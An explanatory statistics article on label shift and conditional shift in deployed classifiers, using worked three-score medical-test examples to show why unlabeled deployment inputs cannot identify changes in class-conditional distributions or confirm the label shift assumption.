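# Changes in class-conditional distributions that unlabeled deployment data cannot detect

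## Label shift and what unlabeled inputs can show

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as chest X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia. Its developers fit it to examples whose true classes, or labels, they know. After deployment, labels usually arrive late or never, and the population that supplies the inputs may come to differ from the one the developers studied. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift. Much of the research on it concerns how much of the change one can infer from the new inputs alone.

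*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces the problem with an imagined pneumonia detector. Its developers train it in August on the previous year's X-rays, and 0.1% of those patients have pneumonia. For several months after deployment, the detector marks roughly 0.1% of patients as positive. In January it marks 5%, and nobody has labels for the January patients.

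The program has not changed, so the X-rays must have. An outbreak would explain the jump, but so might a new scanner, a different mix of referred patients, or a strain of the disease that looks different on film. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) list similar mismatches between laboratory and clinic in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, including inclusion criteria, demographics, prevalence and acquisition equipment. The classifier's output may not distinguish these causes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a change in image characteristics can shift the distribution of model outputs much as a change in prevalence does, and that a correction meant for prevalence may then badly damage the model's calibration.

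Suppose the classifier catches 80% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.02% of healthy patients. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it flags about 0.1% of all patients. If only the prevalence changed, the 5% flagged in January means that about 6.2% of patients have pneumonia. But the classifier would also flag 5% if the prevalence stayed at 0.1% and a new scanner altered the X-rays of healthy patients, raising the false-positive rate to about 4.9%.

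### What the observer knows

The source is the population that supplied the labeled data, here the previous year's patients. The target is the deployment population, here the January patients. Write x for an input and y for its class, with p for probabilities in the source and q for probabilities in the target. The class prior, p(y) or q(y), is the share of a population that belongs to a class; in medicine it is the prevalence. The class-conditional distribution, p(x|y) or q(x|y), is the distribution of inputs among members of one class, for example the range of X-rays that pneumonia patients produce. The input distribution, p(x) or q(x), pools all the inputs and ignores their labels. In any population it is a mixture of the class-conditional distributions, with the class priors as weights:

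q(x) = Σ_j q(y=j) q(x|y=j).

An observer with unlimited data knows the source joint distribution p(x,y) and the target input distribution q(x). p(x,y) determines everything about the source, including its priors, its class-conditional distributions and the probability p(y|x) of each class given an input. q(x) is the left-hand side of the formula above, and the observer sees neither factor on the right. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) and *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) work from the same two known distributions. Assuming unlimited data ensures that a larger sample could not reveal whatever remains unknown. A quantity is identifiable if the observable distributions determine it uniquely.

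This description fits many clinics and may even be generous. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, note that true labels after deployment are often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a post-deployment surveillance plan.

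### Two assumptions about what stays fixed

To get from q(x) to anything about the labels, the observer has to assume some link between source and target. Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is the assumption that the class priors may change while every class-conditional distribution stays fixed:

q(x|y) = p(x|y) for every class y.

Covariate shift is the assumption that the input distribution may change while the probability of each label given the input stays fixed:

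q(y|x) = p(y|x) for every input x.

A change in any class-conditional distribution is a conditional shift and violates the label shift assumption. The new scanner in the example would cause such a shift.

The usual argument for choosing between the two assumptions is causal and comes largely from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012). The paper assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. In handwritten digit recognition, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so the class is the cause and p(x|y) describes the mechanism. If people start writing more 7s, their 7s should look as they did before, which is label shift. When the input is the cause, the same reasoning leads to covariate shift. One of the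 paper's examples is predicting splicing patterns from genomic sequences, where the sequences differ between species but the splicing machinery may be much the same. In weather forecasting the input is also the cause, since today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's rain, so *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) treats label shift as incoherent there.

Diseases cause symptoms, but whether label shift suits a diagnosis task depends largely on where the label came from. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, so when the biopsy provides the label, the disease is the cause of the image. If the label is instead a dermatologist's visual verdict of "benign" or "suspicious", the edit would change it, and the image is the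 cause of the label. The pneumonia example is less clear than it first appears, because its labels record whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia. The image caused the label if the physician diagnosed from the X-ray, but not if the physician relied on blood tests.

Even a correct causal account gives only a reason to expect that the mechanism has not changed. For example, a hospital can replace a scanner in the same month as an outbreak. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption holds when an unobserved variable affects both the input and the label. Age is such a variable in an example from Castro and colleagues, where a model trained on brain scans of mostly older patients is used on a younger population, whose brains look different and whose tumour types occur at different rates.

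The choice between the two assumptions also matters for individual patients. Under label shift, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of pneumonia given an X-ray by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. That ratio is about 66 with the invented figures above, where prevalence rises from 0.1% to 6.2%. An X-ray that indicated a 1% chance of pneumonia in August therefore indicates about 40% in January, whereas under covariate shift it would still indicate 1%. Both assumptions can hold at once in special cases. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a deterministic label. If each input can belong to only one class, its class is certain, and a new prior doesn't change that.

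### Why label shift makes the new prior identifiable

Write π_j for the unknown target prior q(y=j). Under label shift the observer may replace each hidden q(x|y=j) with its known source counterpart, abbreviated p(x|j), and the mixture formula becomes

q(x) = Σ_j π_j p(x|j).

Now only the weights are unknown. Suppose two weight vectors, π and π′, both reproduced q(x). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

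Σ_j (π_j − π′_j) p(x|j) = 0 for all x.

If the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, meaning that no combination of them with coefficients other than zero cancels out everywhere, then every difference π_j − π′_j must be zero. There is one weight vector, and it is the target prior. (For continuous inputs, "everywhere" has to disregard sets of probability zero, a refinement that Garg and colleagues spell out.)

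With two classes, linear independence requires only that the classes have different input distributions. With three or more, it can fail even when all the classes have different input distributions. Suppose class 3's input distribution is an equal mixture of those of classes 1 and 2. Then the priors (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) produce the same input distribution, and no amount of unlabeled data can distinguish them. Garg and colleagues prove that linear independence is necessary in general as well as sufficient, and Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, calls the estimation problem ill-posed without it. The condition depends only on the source distributions, so developers can check it before deployment using labels they already have.

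### The black-box estimator

Fitting a mixture to whole X-rays is difficult, because an image has a very large number of dimensions. Lipton and colleagues get around this by using the classifier's output in place of the image. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry C_ij is the share of source members of class j that the classifier assigns to class i. Let μ_i be the share of target inputs that it assigns to class i. A prediction depends on the input alone, so if the inputs within each class keep their distribution, the predictions within each class do too. Adding up over the classes gives

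C π = μ, and therefore π = C⁻¹ μ.

Developers estimate C from labeled source examples held back from training, and they estimate μ by running the classifier on unlabeled target inputs. They then divide each π_j by the old prior p(y=j) to get an importance weight for class j, and they can use these weights to retrain the classifier for the new population.

Lipton and colleagues prove that this black-box shift estimator converges to the true prior as both samples grow, provided that label shift holds, every class present in the target also occurs in the source, and C is invertible. The classifier does not have to be accurate, and its probabilities do not have to be calibrated. A two-class classifier that is right 60% of the time on each class is enough, although it needs more data than a better one, because their error bound grows as the classifier gets worse at telling classes apart. A classifier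 that flags sick and healthy patients at equal rates cannot be used, because its positive rate is the same at every prevalence.

Epidemiologists have had the two-class version since 1978 under the name Rogan–Gladen estimator. With r for the share of people who test positive, it reads

π = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test detects and specificity the share of non-cases that it clears. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study put the sensitivity at 0.941 and the specificity at 0.969, and the corrected prevalence is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly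 because the specificity rests on 32 people. The formula also needs a sensitivity and specificity that carry over from the validation study to the survey. That is the part of label shift that the estimator actually uses: error rates within each class must stay the same, whatever else happens to the inputs.

Later work has mostly addressed sampling error. Garg and colleagues study a maximum-likelihood alternative that uses the classifier's full probabilities and can cut the mean squared error by a factor of two to ten, provided those probabilities are calibrated. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, describe the confusion-matrix approach as still the most widely adopted. They show that when its point estimates were treated as exact, with 100 source and 100 target examples, prediction sets designed to contain the true label 90% of the time fell well short of that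 rate. They instead construct a confidence region for the importance weights, which is valid at any sample size but, like the estimators, assumes label shift.

### Whether the priors changed, and whether label shift holds

Under the estimator's three conditions, Lipton and colleagues also prove that the class priors are unchanged exactly when the distribution of predictions is unchanged. An observer can therefore test for a changed prior without target labels, by comparing the classifier's predictions on source and target inputs with a standard two-sample test. They tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, after removing a fraction of the 5s from the source data. The test kept to its nominal false-alarm rate when no 5s were removed, and when half were removed it detected the difference more reliably than a test that compared the images directly. In *Sequential label shift detection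 in classification data*, Evans and G’Sell (2024) apply the idea to a stream of patients with fever, aiming to raise an alarm soon after the prevalence of dengue changes.

For the pneumonia classifier, such a test would reject almost at once, since 5% is so far from 0.1%. Under the label shift assumption, the rejection implies that the prevalence has changed, but without that assumption it implies only that the January population differs somehow from the source. Without the assumption, a failure to reject is also weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because inputs can change without affecting the predictions. Roschewitz and colleagues found that tests on model outputs detected fewer than 5% of the changes they made to the proportion of women in sets of chest X-rays.

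The estimator gives little help in checking whether label shift holds. With the invented error rates, any positive rate between 0.02% and 80% corresponds to a possible prevalence, so the formula returns a plausible number in nearly every case. If the scanner caused the change in January, the formula still returns 6.2% when the true prevalence is 0.1%, and more patients only narrow the confidence interval around 6.2%. Checking the assumption requires looking at more of the input than the predicted class. Lipton and colleagues suggest a kernel test that compares the target inputs with source inputs reweighted to the estimated prior. Even with unlimited data, that test can detect a change within a class only if q(x) is no longer a mixture of the source class-conditional distributions.

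## How to construct a conditional shift that unlabeled inputs cannot reveal

A target population can violate label shift and still have an input distribution that is a mixture of the source class-conditional distributions. This happens when the changes within the classes and the change in the priors together produce an input distribution that a change in priors alone could also have produced. An example with three possible inputs shows how.

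A medical test gives each person a score that is low, mid or high, and the probabilities below always follow that order. In the source, healthy people score (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and ill people (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The prevalence is 20%, so the source input distribution is

0.8 × (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) + 0.2 × (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) = (0.58, 0.22, 0.20).

The classifier labels everyone with a high score as ill. It correctly classifies 90% of healthy people and 60% of ill people, for an overall accuracy of 84%. After deployment, the scores have the distribution (0.46, 0.24, 0.30). The classifier now flags 30% of people instead of 20%, and nobody knows which of them are ill.

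### Four populations with the same scores

In world A, label shift holds and the prevalence has doubled to 40%. Healthy and ill people score as they did before, and

0.6 × (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) + 0.4 × (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) = (0.46, 0.24, 0.30).

In world B, healthy people score as before, but ill people now score lower and the prevalence has risen to 60%. In world C, ill people score as before and the prevalence is still 20%, but healthy people now score higher. In world D, people are ill exactly when their score is not high.

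| World | Scores of healthy people | Scores of ill people | Prevalence | Accuracy | Share of flagged people who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 40% | 78% | 80% |
| B | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.30, 0.267, 0.433) | 60% | 62% | 87% |
| C | (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 20% | 74% | 40% |
| D | (0, 0, 1) | (0.657, 0.343, 0) | 70% | 0% | 0% |

In every row, the average of the two score distributions, weighted by prevalence, is (0.46, 0.24, 0.30), up to rounding. The positive rate is 30% in every world, so the black-box estimator always gives (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 40%, which is the true prevalence only in world A.

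The right response would differ between the worlds. In each one, the classifier flags 300 of 1,000 people. It misses 160 ill people in world A and 340 in world B. In world C it misses only 80, but 180 of the 300 people it flags are healthy. A clinic that believed it was in world A might reasonably open more treatment places. In world C it would be treating mostly healthy people, and would do better to find out why their scores had risen.

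World D shows how far the disagreement can go, though nobody would expect to see it in a clinic. Worlds B and C are more ordinary, since a higher score still means a higher chance of illness in both.

### The general recipe

All four worlds come from the same recipe. Keep the target inputs as they are, and choose for each input x what share η_j(x) of the people with that input belongs to class j. The shares must not be negative, and at each x they must sum to one over the classes. Then define the joint distribution of inputs and labels as

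q(x, y=j) = η_j(x) q(x).

Summing over the classes gives back q(x), because the shares sum to one. The input distribution therefore comes out right for every choice of η. The priors and class-conditional distributions follow from the definition:

q_j = ∫ η_j(x) q(x) dx,  q(x|y=j) = η_j(x) q(x) / q_j.

(For inputs that take separate values, such as the three scores, the integral is a sum. A class with q_j = 0 has no members and needs no distribution.)

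In the example, we only need to choose the probability of illness at each score. World B has the probabilities (0.391, 0.667, 0.867). Its prevalence is 0.46 × 0.391 + 0.24 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.867 = 0.60, and the share of ill people with a low score is 0.46 × 0.391 / 0.60 = 0.30, as in the table.

The recipe also produces every population that fits the unlabeled data. Any population with the input distribution q(x) has some probability of each label at each input, and those probabilities are its η. The populations that fit therefore correspond one to one with the possible functions η, apart from differences on sets of probability zero. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, calls the estimation of target priors ill-posed for this reason, unless one restricts the possible joint distributions. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled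 Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, likewise note that the label probabilities in the target "can shift arbitrarily" even when the observer knows p(x,y) and q(x) perfectly. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024), a theoretical paper on distribution shift, gives a geometric example in which a learner has to decide whether to classify points in a plane by their horizontal or their vertical coordinate. The learner can never settle the choice from labeled source points and unlabeled target points, because the candidate targets differ only in how their points are labeled.

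With three scores, η consists of three numbers between 0 and 1, so each population that fits the unlabeled inputs is a point in a cube. Across the cube, the prevalence and the accuracy each range from 0% to 100%. Knowing the prevalence would narrow the range of accuracies but not determine the accuracy. If the prevalence is known to be 40%, and c is the probability of illness at a high score, the accuracy is 0.3 + 0.6c, which can be anywhere from 30% to 90%. World A has c = 0.8 and an accuracy of 78%.

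Only one point in the cube satisfies label shift. Suppose that q(x) is a mixture of linearly independent source class-conditional distributions with weights π_j. Then the choice

η_j(x) = π_j p(x|j) / q(x)

gives each class the prior π_j and exactly its old distribution p(x|j), so label shift holds. No other population with these inputs satisfies it, because linear independence allows only one set of weights, and the weights and the source class-conditional distributions together determine the whole population. In the example the single point is (0.087, 0.5, 0.8), which is world A. Every other point in the cube is an undetectable conditional shift.

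This limits what one can conclude from the uniqueness result in Garg and colleagues' 2020 paper, which assumes label shift from the start. Without that assumption, the same algebra shows only that at most one label shift could explain the data, not that label shift actually occurred.

Unlabeled inputs leave the prevalence undetermined even if we exclude most of the cube by requiring the scores to keep their relative meaning. In the source, the odds of illness are 0.036 at a low score, 0.375 at a mid score and 1.5 at a high score, so the odds at a high score are four times those at a mid score. Keeping these ratios in the target means that all three odds change by the same factor. Multiplying them by 8/3 gives world A, multiplying them by 10 gives a prevalence of 59%, and dividing them by 4 gives 11%. Every prevalence strictly between 0% and 100% corresponds to some factor. Tasche calls this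 kind of change factorizable joint shift and reports that with two classes it is always compatible with any target prior. Tasche's earlier paper, *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), shows that with several classes, too, one can specify the target's input distribution and class priors separately and find a shift of this kind that produces both.

### Shifts built from the source classes

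The recipe with η covers every possible case but gives no idea of how such a shift might come about. A narrower construction does, because it builds the new classes out of the old ones. Suppose that the members of class j in the target are a blend of people, and that a share T_ij of them have inputs distributed like those of class i in the source. The new class-conditional distributions are

q(x|y=j) = Σ_i T_ij p(x|i).

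The entries of T are shares, so they are nonnegative and each column sums to one. If nobody has changed, T is the identity matrix and label shift holds.

Write q for the column of true target priors (q_1, …, q_k). Adding up the classes gives

q(x) = Σ_j q_j Σ_i T_ij p(x|i) = Σ_i (Tq)_i p(x|i).

The input distribution depends on T and q only through the product Tq. Any pair that satisfies

Tq = π

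has the same inputs as a pure change of priors to π.

In world B, healthy people are unchanged, so their column of T is (1, 0), with healthy first. The column for ill people is (1/3, 2/3), because

1/3 × (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) + 2/3 × (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) = (0.30, 0.267, 0.433).

A third of ill people score like healthy people. With a prevalence of 60%, the share of the population that scores like the source's ill people is 2/3 × 0.60 = 0.40, the second entry of π. In world C, the ill column is (0, 1) and the healthy column is (3/4, 1/4), so a quarter of healthy people score like ill people. With a prevalence of 20%, the share is 0.20 + 1/4 × 0.80, which is again 0.40.

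The construction also makes plain why the estimator fails. In the target, the classifier's confusion matrix is no longer C but CT, since each new class is a blend of old ones. The predictions therefore have the distribution

μ = CTq = Cπ,

and the estimator, which multiplies by C⁻¹, returns π. The true priors q have dropped out. Switching to the maximum-likelihood estimator makes no difference, because Garg and colleagues show that both methods look for weights with which the source classes reproduce the target distribution of some quantity computed from the inputs. The weights π do this exactly for every such quantity. When the usual conditions for these estimators hold, they all converge to 40% in the example, and their agreement is no evidence that 40% is right.

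How wrong the answer is depends on how many people have changed. Suppose that healthy people stay as they were and that a share s of the ill still score like the source's ill people. Any prevalence that satisfies

prevalence × s = 0.40

fits the target scores. If s is 80%, the prevalence is 50%, and if s is 50%, it is 80%. The classifier's accuracy in this family is 1.1 − 0.8 × prevalence, so it falls from 78% to 70% and 46% in these cases. The clinic would still compute 78% from the label shift formula.

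*Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) describes an extreme case in which the inputs lose all information about the priors. The positives keep their old distribution, and the negatives take on the same distribution. Both columns of T are then (0, 1), so Tq = (0, 1) for every q, and an estimator that relies on label shift puts the share of positives at 100%. One of the paper's simulations includes this case. Its source scores are normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 0 for negatives and 2 for positives, and the mean for target negatives varies. When that mean reaches 2, the target scores have the same distribution as those of an all-positive population, although the true share of positives is 60%.

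The space of such shifts grows quickly with the number of classes. For k classes, T has k(k − 1) free entries and q has k − 1, while the equation Tq = π imposes k − 1 conditions. The set of populations with identical inputs therefore has k(k − 1) dimensions. For ten diseases, that is 90 dimensions, and the unlabeled inputs determine only the nine free numbers in π. In some of these populations, two diseases have swapped both their appearances and their frequencies.

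The mixing construction cannot produce everything in the cube. It cannot produce World D, where no ill person has a high score, because at least 10% of people in any blend of the two source classes have high scores.

### Milder cases or different labels

In a medical setting, the matrix T can describe a change in the patients themselves. In world B, the hospital that supplied the source data might have seen mostly advanced cases, while the target population includes many ill people who score like healthy people because the test barely registers their illness. The estimator counts only the 40% who score like the source's ill patients as ill and assigns everyone else to the healthy class. In world C, a quarter of the people in the healthy class might have another condition that raises their scores.

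On this reading, the shift is exactly undetectable only if the mild cases happen to score like healthy people, or like some blend of the two source classes. Suppose instead that the prevalence is 40% and milder illness mostly produces mid scores, so that ill people score (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). The target inputs are then distributed as (0.46, 0.36, 0.18). Label shift cannot produce this distribution at any prevalence, because 46% low scores would require a prevalence of 40%, which would give 24% mid scores rather than 36%. With enough data, a consistency test would detect the mismatch. Still, the coincidence is more likely than it may seem. When an infection is too recent for a test to pick up, there is no reason to expect the infected person to score differently from a healthy one. How often mild illness behaves like this in practice is an empirical question.

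T can also be read as a change in the labels, with the patients staying the same. In world A, 40% of people are ill by the source's criteria. World B results if doctors adopt a broader definition that counts a third of the previously healthy people as ill. The prevalence rises to 0.40 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 60%, and a third of the ill have the scores of healthy people. World C results if doctors instead adopt a stricter definition that excludes half of the people previously counted as ill.

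The change in diagnostic criteria is undetectable here without any coincidence, because writing a different diagnosis in a record does not alter anyone's score. The reclassified people don't even have to be typical of their old class. Suppose the new definition adds exactly the formerly healthy people with a mid score. They make up 12% of the population in world A, so the prevalence rises to 52%, and the classifier's accuracy, judged by the new labels, drops from 78% to 66%. The score distribution among ill people becomes (0.077, 0.462, 0.462), which is not a mixture of the source classes' distributions, but the input distribution is still (0.46, 0.24, 0.30). In general, if label shift would hold under the old criteria, no change of criteria is detectable from unlabeled inputs, however selective the change.

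### The same ambiguity in learning from noisy labels

Researchers who study mislabeled training data have worked with the same equations for years. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, start from a problem in nuclear safeguards. Certain detectors register both neutrons and gamma rays, and a classifier has to tell the two kinds of pulse apart. Pure training samples are not available, because the fission that emits neutrons also emits gamma rays, and some background radiation always gets in. Each labeled sample is therefore a blend:

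observed class 0 = (1 − ε_0) × true class 0 + ε_0 × true class 1,
observed class 1 = (1 − ε_1) × true class 1 + ε_1 × true class 0.

These are contamination models. Enough data determines the left-hand sides, and the task is to recover the true classes and the two error rates. Blanchard and colleagues show that many solutions fit. In the trivial solution, there is no noise and the observed classes are the true ones. Any solution can also be turned into another by swapping the two true classes and replacing each error rate with one minus itself. Assuming that the error rates sum to less than one rules out the swapped solution.

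Under that assumption they describe the whole set of solutions, and their formulas apply directly to the source data of the three-score example. Suppose the source labels might be wrong at random within each class. The recorded score distributions, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the healthy and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for the ill, could be the true ones, with no labels wrong. At the other extreme, the truly healthy could have the distribution (0.82, 0.18, 0) and the truly ill (0, 0.317, 0.683), with 14.6% of the "healthy" labels and 12.2% of the "ill" labels wrong. The possible pairs of error rates fill a four-sided region between these two corners. Blanchard and colleagues get a unique solution by adding a condition that selects the most separated pair of classes.

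*Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott, 2017) extends the setting to many classes, where the learner sees several samples, each a different mixture of unknown base distributions. Unlike this learner, the observer of a deployed classifier knows the base distributions, which here are the source class-conditional distributions. But the observer receives all the target inputs in one pool, while the learner receives a separate sample for each noisy label.

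Work on noisy labels often describes the errors with a transition matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded label for each true one. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) treats two pairs of such matrices as equivalent when they have the same product, since only the product can be determined from the data. In one wrong solution that fits the data, the noise matrix is the identity and the model predicts the noisy labels. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) makes the same point by splitting a transition matrix into two factors. Label shift is the counterpart of this identity solution in the equation Tq = π. Setting T to the identity and q to π always works and is the simplest solution, but it fits the data no better than the others.

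Knowing T would largely remove the difficulty. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) treats label noise, partial labels and similar problems as linear maps acting on distributions, and shows that a learner who knows the map can correct for the corruption if the map has a suitable inverse. In world B, knowing that a third of the ill score like healthy people would be enough to calculate the prevalence as 0.40 / (2/3) = 60%, but that fraction cannot be learned from unlabeled inputs.

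Learning from positive and unlabeled examples is a closely related problem, and its results give exact limits for the example. In molecular biology, a successful experiment can show that a protein is an enzyme, but a failed one does not show that it isn't. Researchers therefore have a sample of positives with distribution f_1 and an unlabeled sample with distribution f, and they write

f(x) = α f_1(x) + (1 − α) f_0(x),

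where α is the share of positives and f_0, the distribution of negatives, is unknown. Jain, White and colleagues (2016), in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions*, prove that every α above zero fits, up to a maximum α* equal to the smallest value of f(x)/f_1(x). The reason is that one can always move some of the positives into the negative class and call the result f_0.

World C has this structure if the clinic trusts the source distribution of ill people and assumes nothing about healthy ones. The ratios of the target inputs to the ill distribution are 0.46/0.1 = 4.6, 0.24/0.3 = 0.8 and 0.30/0.6 = 0.5. The smallest is 0.5, so any prevalence up to 50% is possible, including world C's 20%. If the clinic instead trusts only the distribution of healthy people, as in world B, the smallest ratio is 0.46/0.7 = 0.657, so at most 65.7% of people are healthy and the prevalence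 is at least 34.3%. The unlabeled data bound the prevalence in both cases, but they give an exact figure only if both classes have kept their distributions.

These limits also assume that the source labels are correct. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2016) allows for mistakes in the positive sample and finds that neither the share of positives in the unlabeled data nor the share of correct labels in the positive sample is identifiable in general. For example, if 10% of the people labeled "ill" in the source were healthy, the highest possible prevalence would be 45% instead of 50%.

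### Shifts that leave the inputs unchanged

In worlds A to D the classifier flags more people than before, so the clinic knows that something has changed. But a conditional shift can also leave the input distribution exactly the same as in the source. The same construction produces such a shift when p(x) replaces the new input distribution and the old priors replace π.

Suppose that the prevalence doubles from 20% to 40%, that healthy people score as before, and that half of the ill now score like healthy people. Ill people then score

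1/2 × (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) + 1/2 × (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) = (0.40, 0.25, 0.35),

and the input distribution is

0.6 × (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) + 0.4 × (0.40, 0.25, 0.35) = (0.58, 0.22, 0.20),

the same as in the source. The classifier flags 20% of people, as it always has. Its sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 35% and its accuracy from 84% to 68%. Out of 1,000 people it used to miss 80 who were ill, and it now misses 260. A clinic that follows up only on flagged patients could even get the impression that the classifier has improved, because 70% of them turn out to be ill, compared with 60% before.

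A monitor that looks only at inputs cannot detect this shift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that if the input distribution stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic computed from the inputs. This includes the classifier's predictions and confidence scores, and any test that compares them with the source. The paper also cites a 2024 benchmark by Lukats and colleagues, in which detectors that used no labels missed changes in the label probabilities unless the inputs changed as well.

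*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) sorts changes by whether they affect the inputs, the relation between inputs and labels, or both, and states that only changes that affect the inputs can be detected without labels. The change in world B affects both, so it would count as detectable. But a monitor in world B detects only that the scores have moved from (0.58, 0.22, 0.20) to (0.46, 0.24, 0.30), and the same move occurs in world A. Han and colleagues draw a similar line for prediction sets under unrestricted shift, where unlabeled inputs show how the inputs have moved but guarantees for individual classes require a labeled sample from the target.

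The prevalence does not have to change either. If it stays at 20% while 40% of the ill score like healthy people and 10% of the healthy score like ill people, each of these groups makes up 8% of the population, so their effects on the scores cancel. Ill people now score (0.34, 0.26, 0.40) and healthy people (0.64, 0.21, 0.15), and the total is again (0.58, 0.22, 0.20). The classifier's sensitivity has dropped to 40%, its specificity to 85% and its accuracy to 76%. A clinic that knew the exact prevalence from another source would still find that it matched the estimator's answer of 20%.

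## Why passing a consistency test does not confirm label shift

The kernel test that Lipton and colleagues suggest for checking label shift gives every labeled source example the estimated importance weight of its class, ŵ_j = π̂_j / p(y=j), and compares the reweighted source inputs with the target inputs. The kernel k(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. With n source examples (x_i, y_i) and m target inputs x′_j, the statistic is

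‖ (1/n) Σ_i ŵ(y_i) k(x_i, ·) − (1/m) Σ_j k(x′_j, ·) ‖²,

the squared distance between the average kernel functions of the two samples. If label shift holds, this distance should be no larger than sampling error would make it.

That is correct, but the converse doesn't follow. In world A of the three-score example, where label shift holds, the weights are 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for healthy people and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for ill people. The reweighted source scores are

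0.75 × 0.8 × (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) + 2 × 0.2 × (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) = (0.46, 0.24, 0.30),

which matches the target exactly. In worlds B, C and D the estimator returns the same 40%, so the weights are the same and the match is just as good. The distance shrinks to zero in all four worlds as the samples grow.

### A consistency test with a stated gap

Vaz and colleagues developed a formal consistency test, which checks whether the target inputs could have come from some mixture of the source classes. They use a single number g(x) computed from the input, such as a classifier's estimated probability that the input is positive. Their "weak prior shift" assumption requires only that the distribution of g within each class stay fixed.

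Write F_1 and F_0 for the cumulative distribution functions of g among source positives and source negatives, and F for that of all target inputs. Proposition 14 in the paper states that under weak prior shift there is a p between 0 and 1 such that

p F_1 + (1 − p) F_0 = F.

To prove this, we split F into the distributions of the target's positives and negatives, then replace each with its source counterpart. The resulting p is the true share of positives.

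The test's null hypothesis is that some such p exists. Vaz and colleagues point out that this can be true even when weak prior shift is false. In their Example 1, the extreme case from the previous section, the negatives take on the positives' distribution, so p = 1 fits regardless of the true share of positives.

The test statistic T is the smallest distance, over all values of p, between the fitted mixture and the target distribution, both estimated from samples. One suitable distance is Kolmogorov's, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. To find out how large T should be when the null hypothesis is true, the algorithm simulates:

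1. It estimates the share of positives in the target and smooths the source scores of each class into a density.
2. It draws artificial source and target samples of the original sizes from these densities, mixing the target sample in the estimated proportion.
3. It recomputes T for each artificial data set, in which weak prior shift holds by construction.

The p-value is the share of artificial data sets in which T is at least as large as in the real data. (The printed algorithm has this inequality the wrong way round, evidently a slip.)

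Vaz and colleagues knew of no earlier test of the label shift assumption. The tests others had proposed, which *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) reviews, mostly check for changes in the class priors and assume label shift. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) shows why this assumption matters in a sequential test that fills in missing labels with a model's predictions. A deviation from the expected pattern indicates changed priors if the class-conditional distributions are fixed, but a changed relation between inputs and labels if the input distribution is fixed.

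### The simulated violations

Vaz and colleagues tried their test on four simulated scenarios. Positives make up 20% of the source and 60% of the target, and their scores have the same distribution in both. The score distribution of the target negatives depends on a parameter γ, and the label shift assumption holds at only one value of γ.

| Scenario | Source negatives | Positives | Target negatives | Assumption holds | Other exact fits |
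|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | N(0, 1) | N(2, 1) | N(γ, 1) | γ = 0 | γ = 2 |
| Exponential | Exp(1) | Exp(5) | Exp(γ) | γ = 1 | γ = 5 |
| Gaussian-exponential | N(1, 1) | Exp(1) | N(γ, 1) | γ = 1 | none |
| Beta | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 10) | Beta(γ, 1) | γ = 1 | none |

At a significance level of 5%, the test rejected about 5% of the time when the assumption held. When the assumption was false, the test's power was generally high but dipped at some values of γ. Vaz and colleagues attribute the dips to Example 1.

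The Gaussian scenario with γ = 2 is an exact example of this. The true share of positives is 60%, but all target scores follow N(2, 1), so p = 1 fits perfectly and more data would only make the fit look better.

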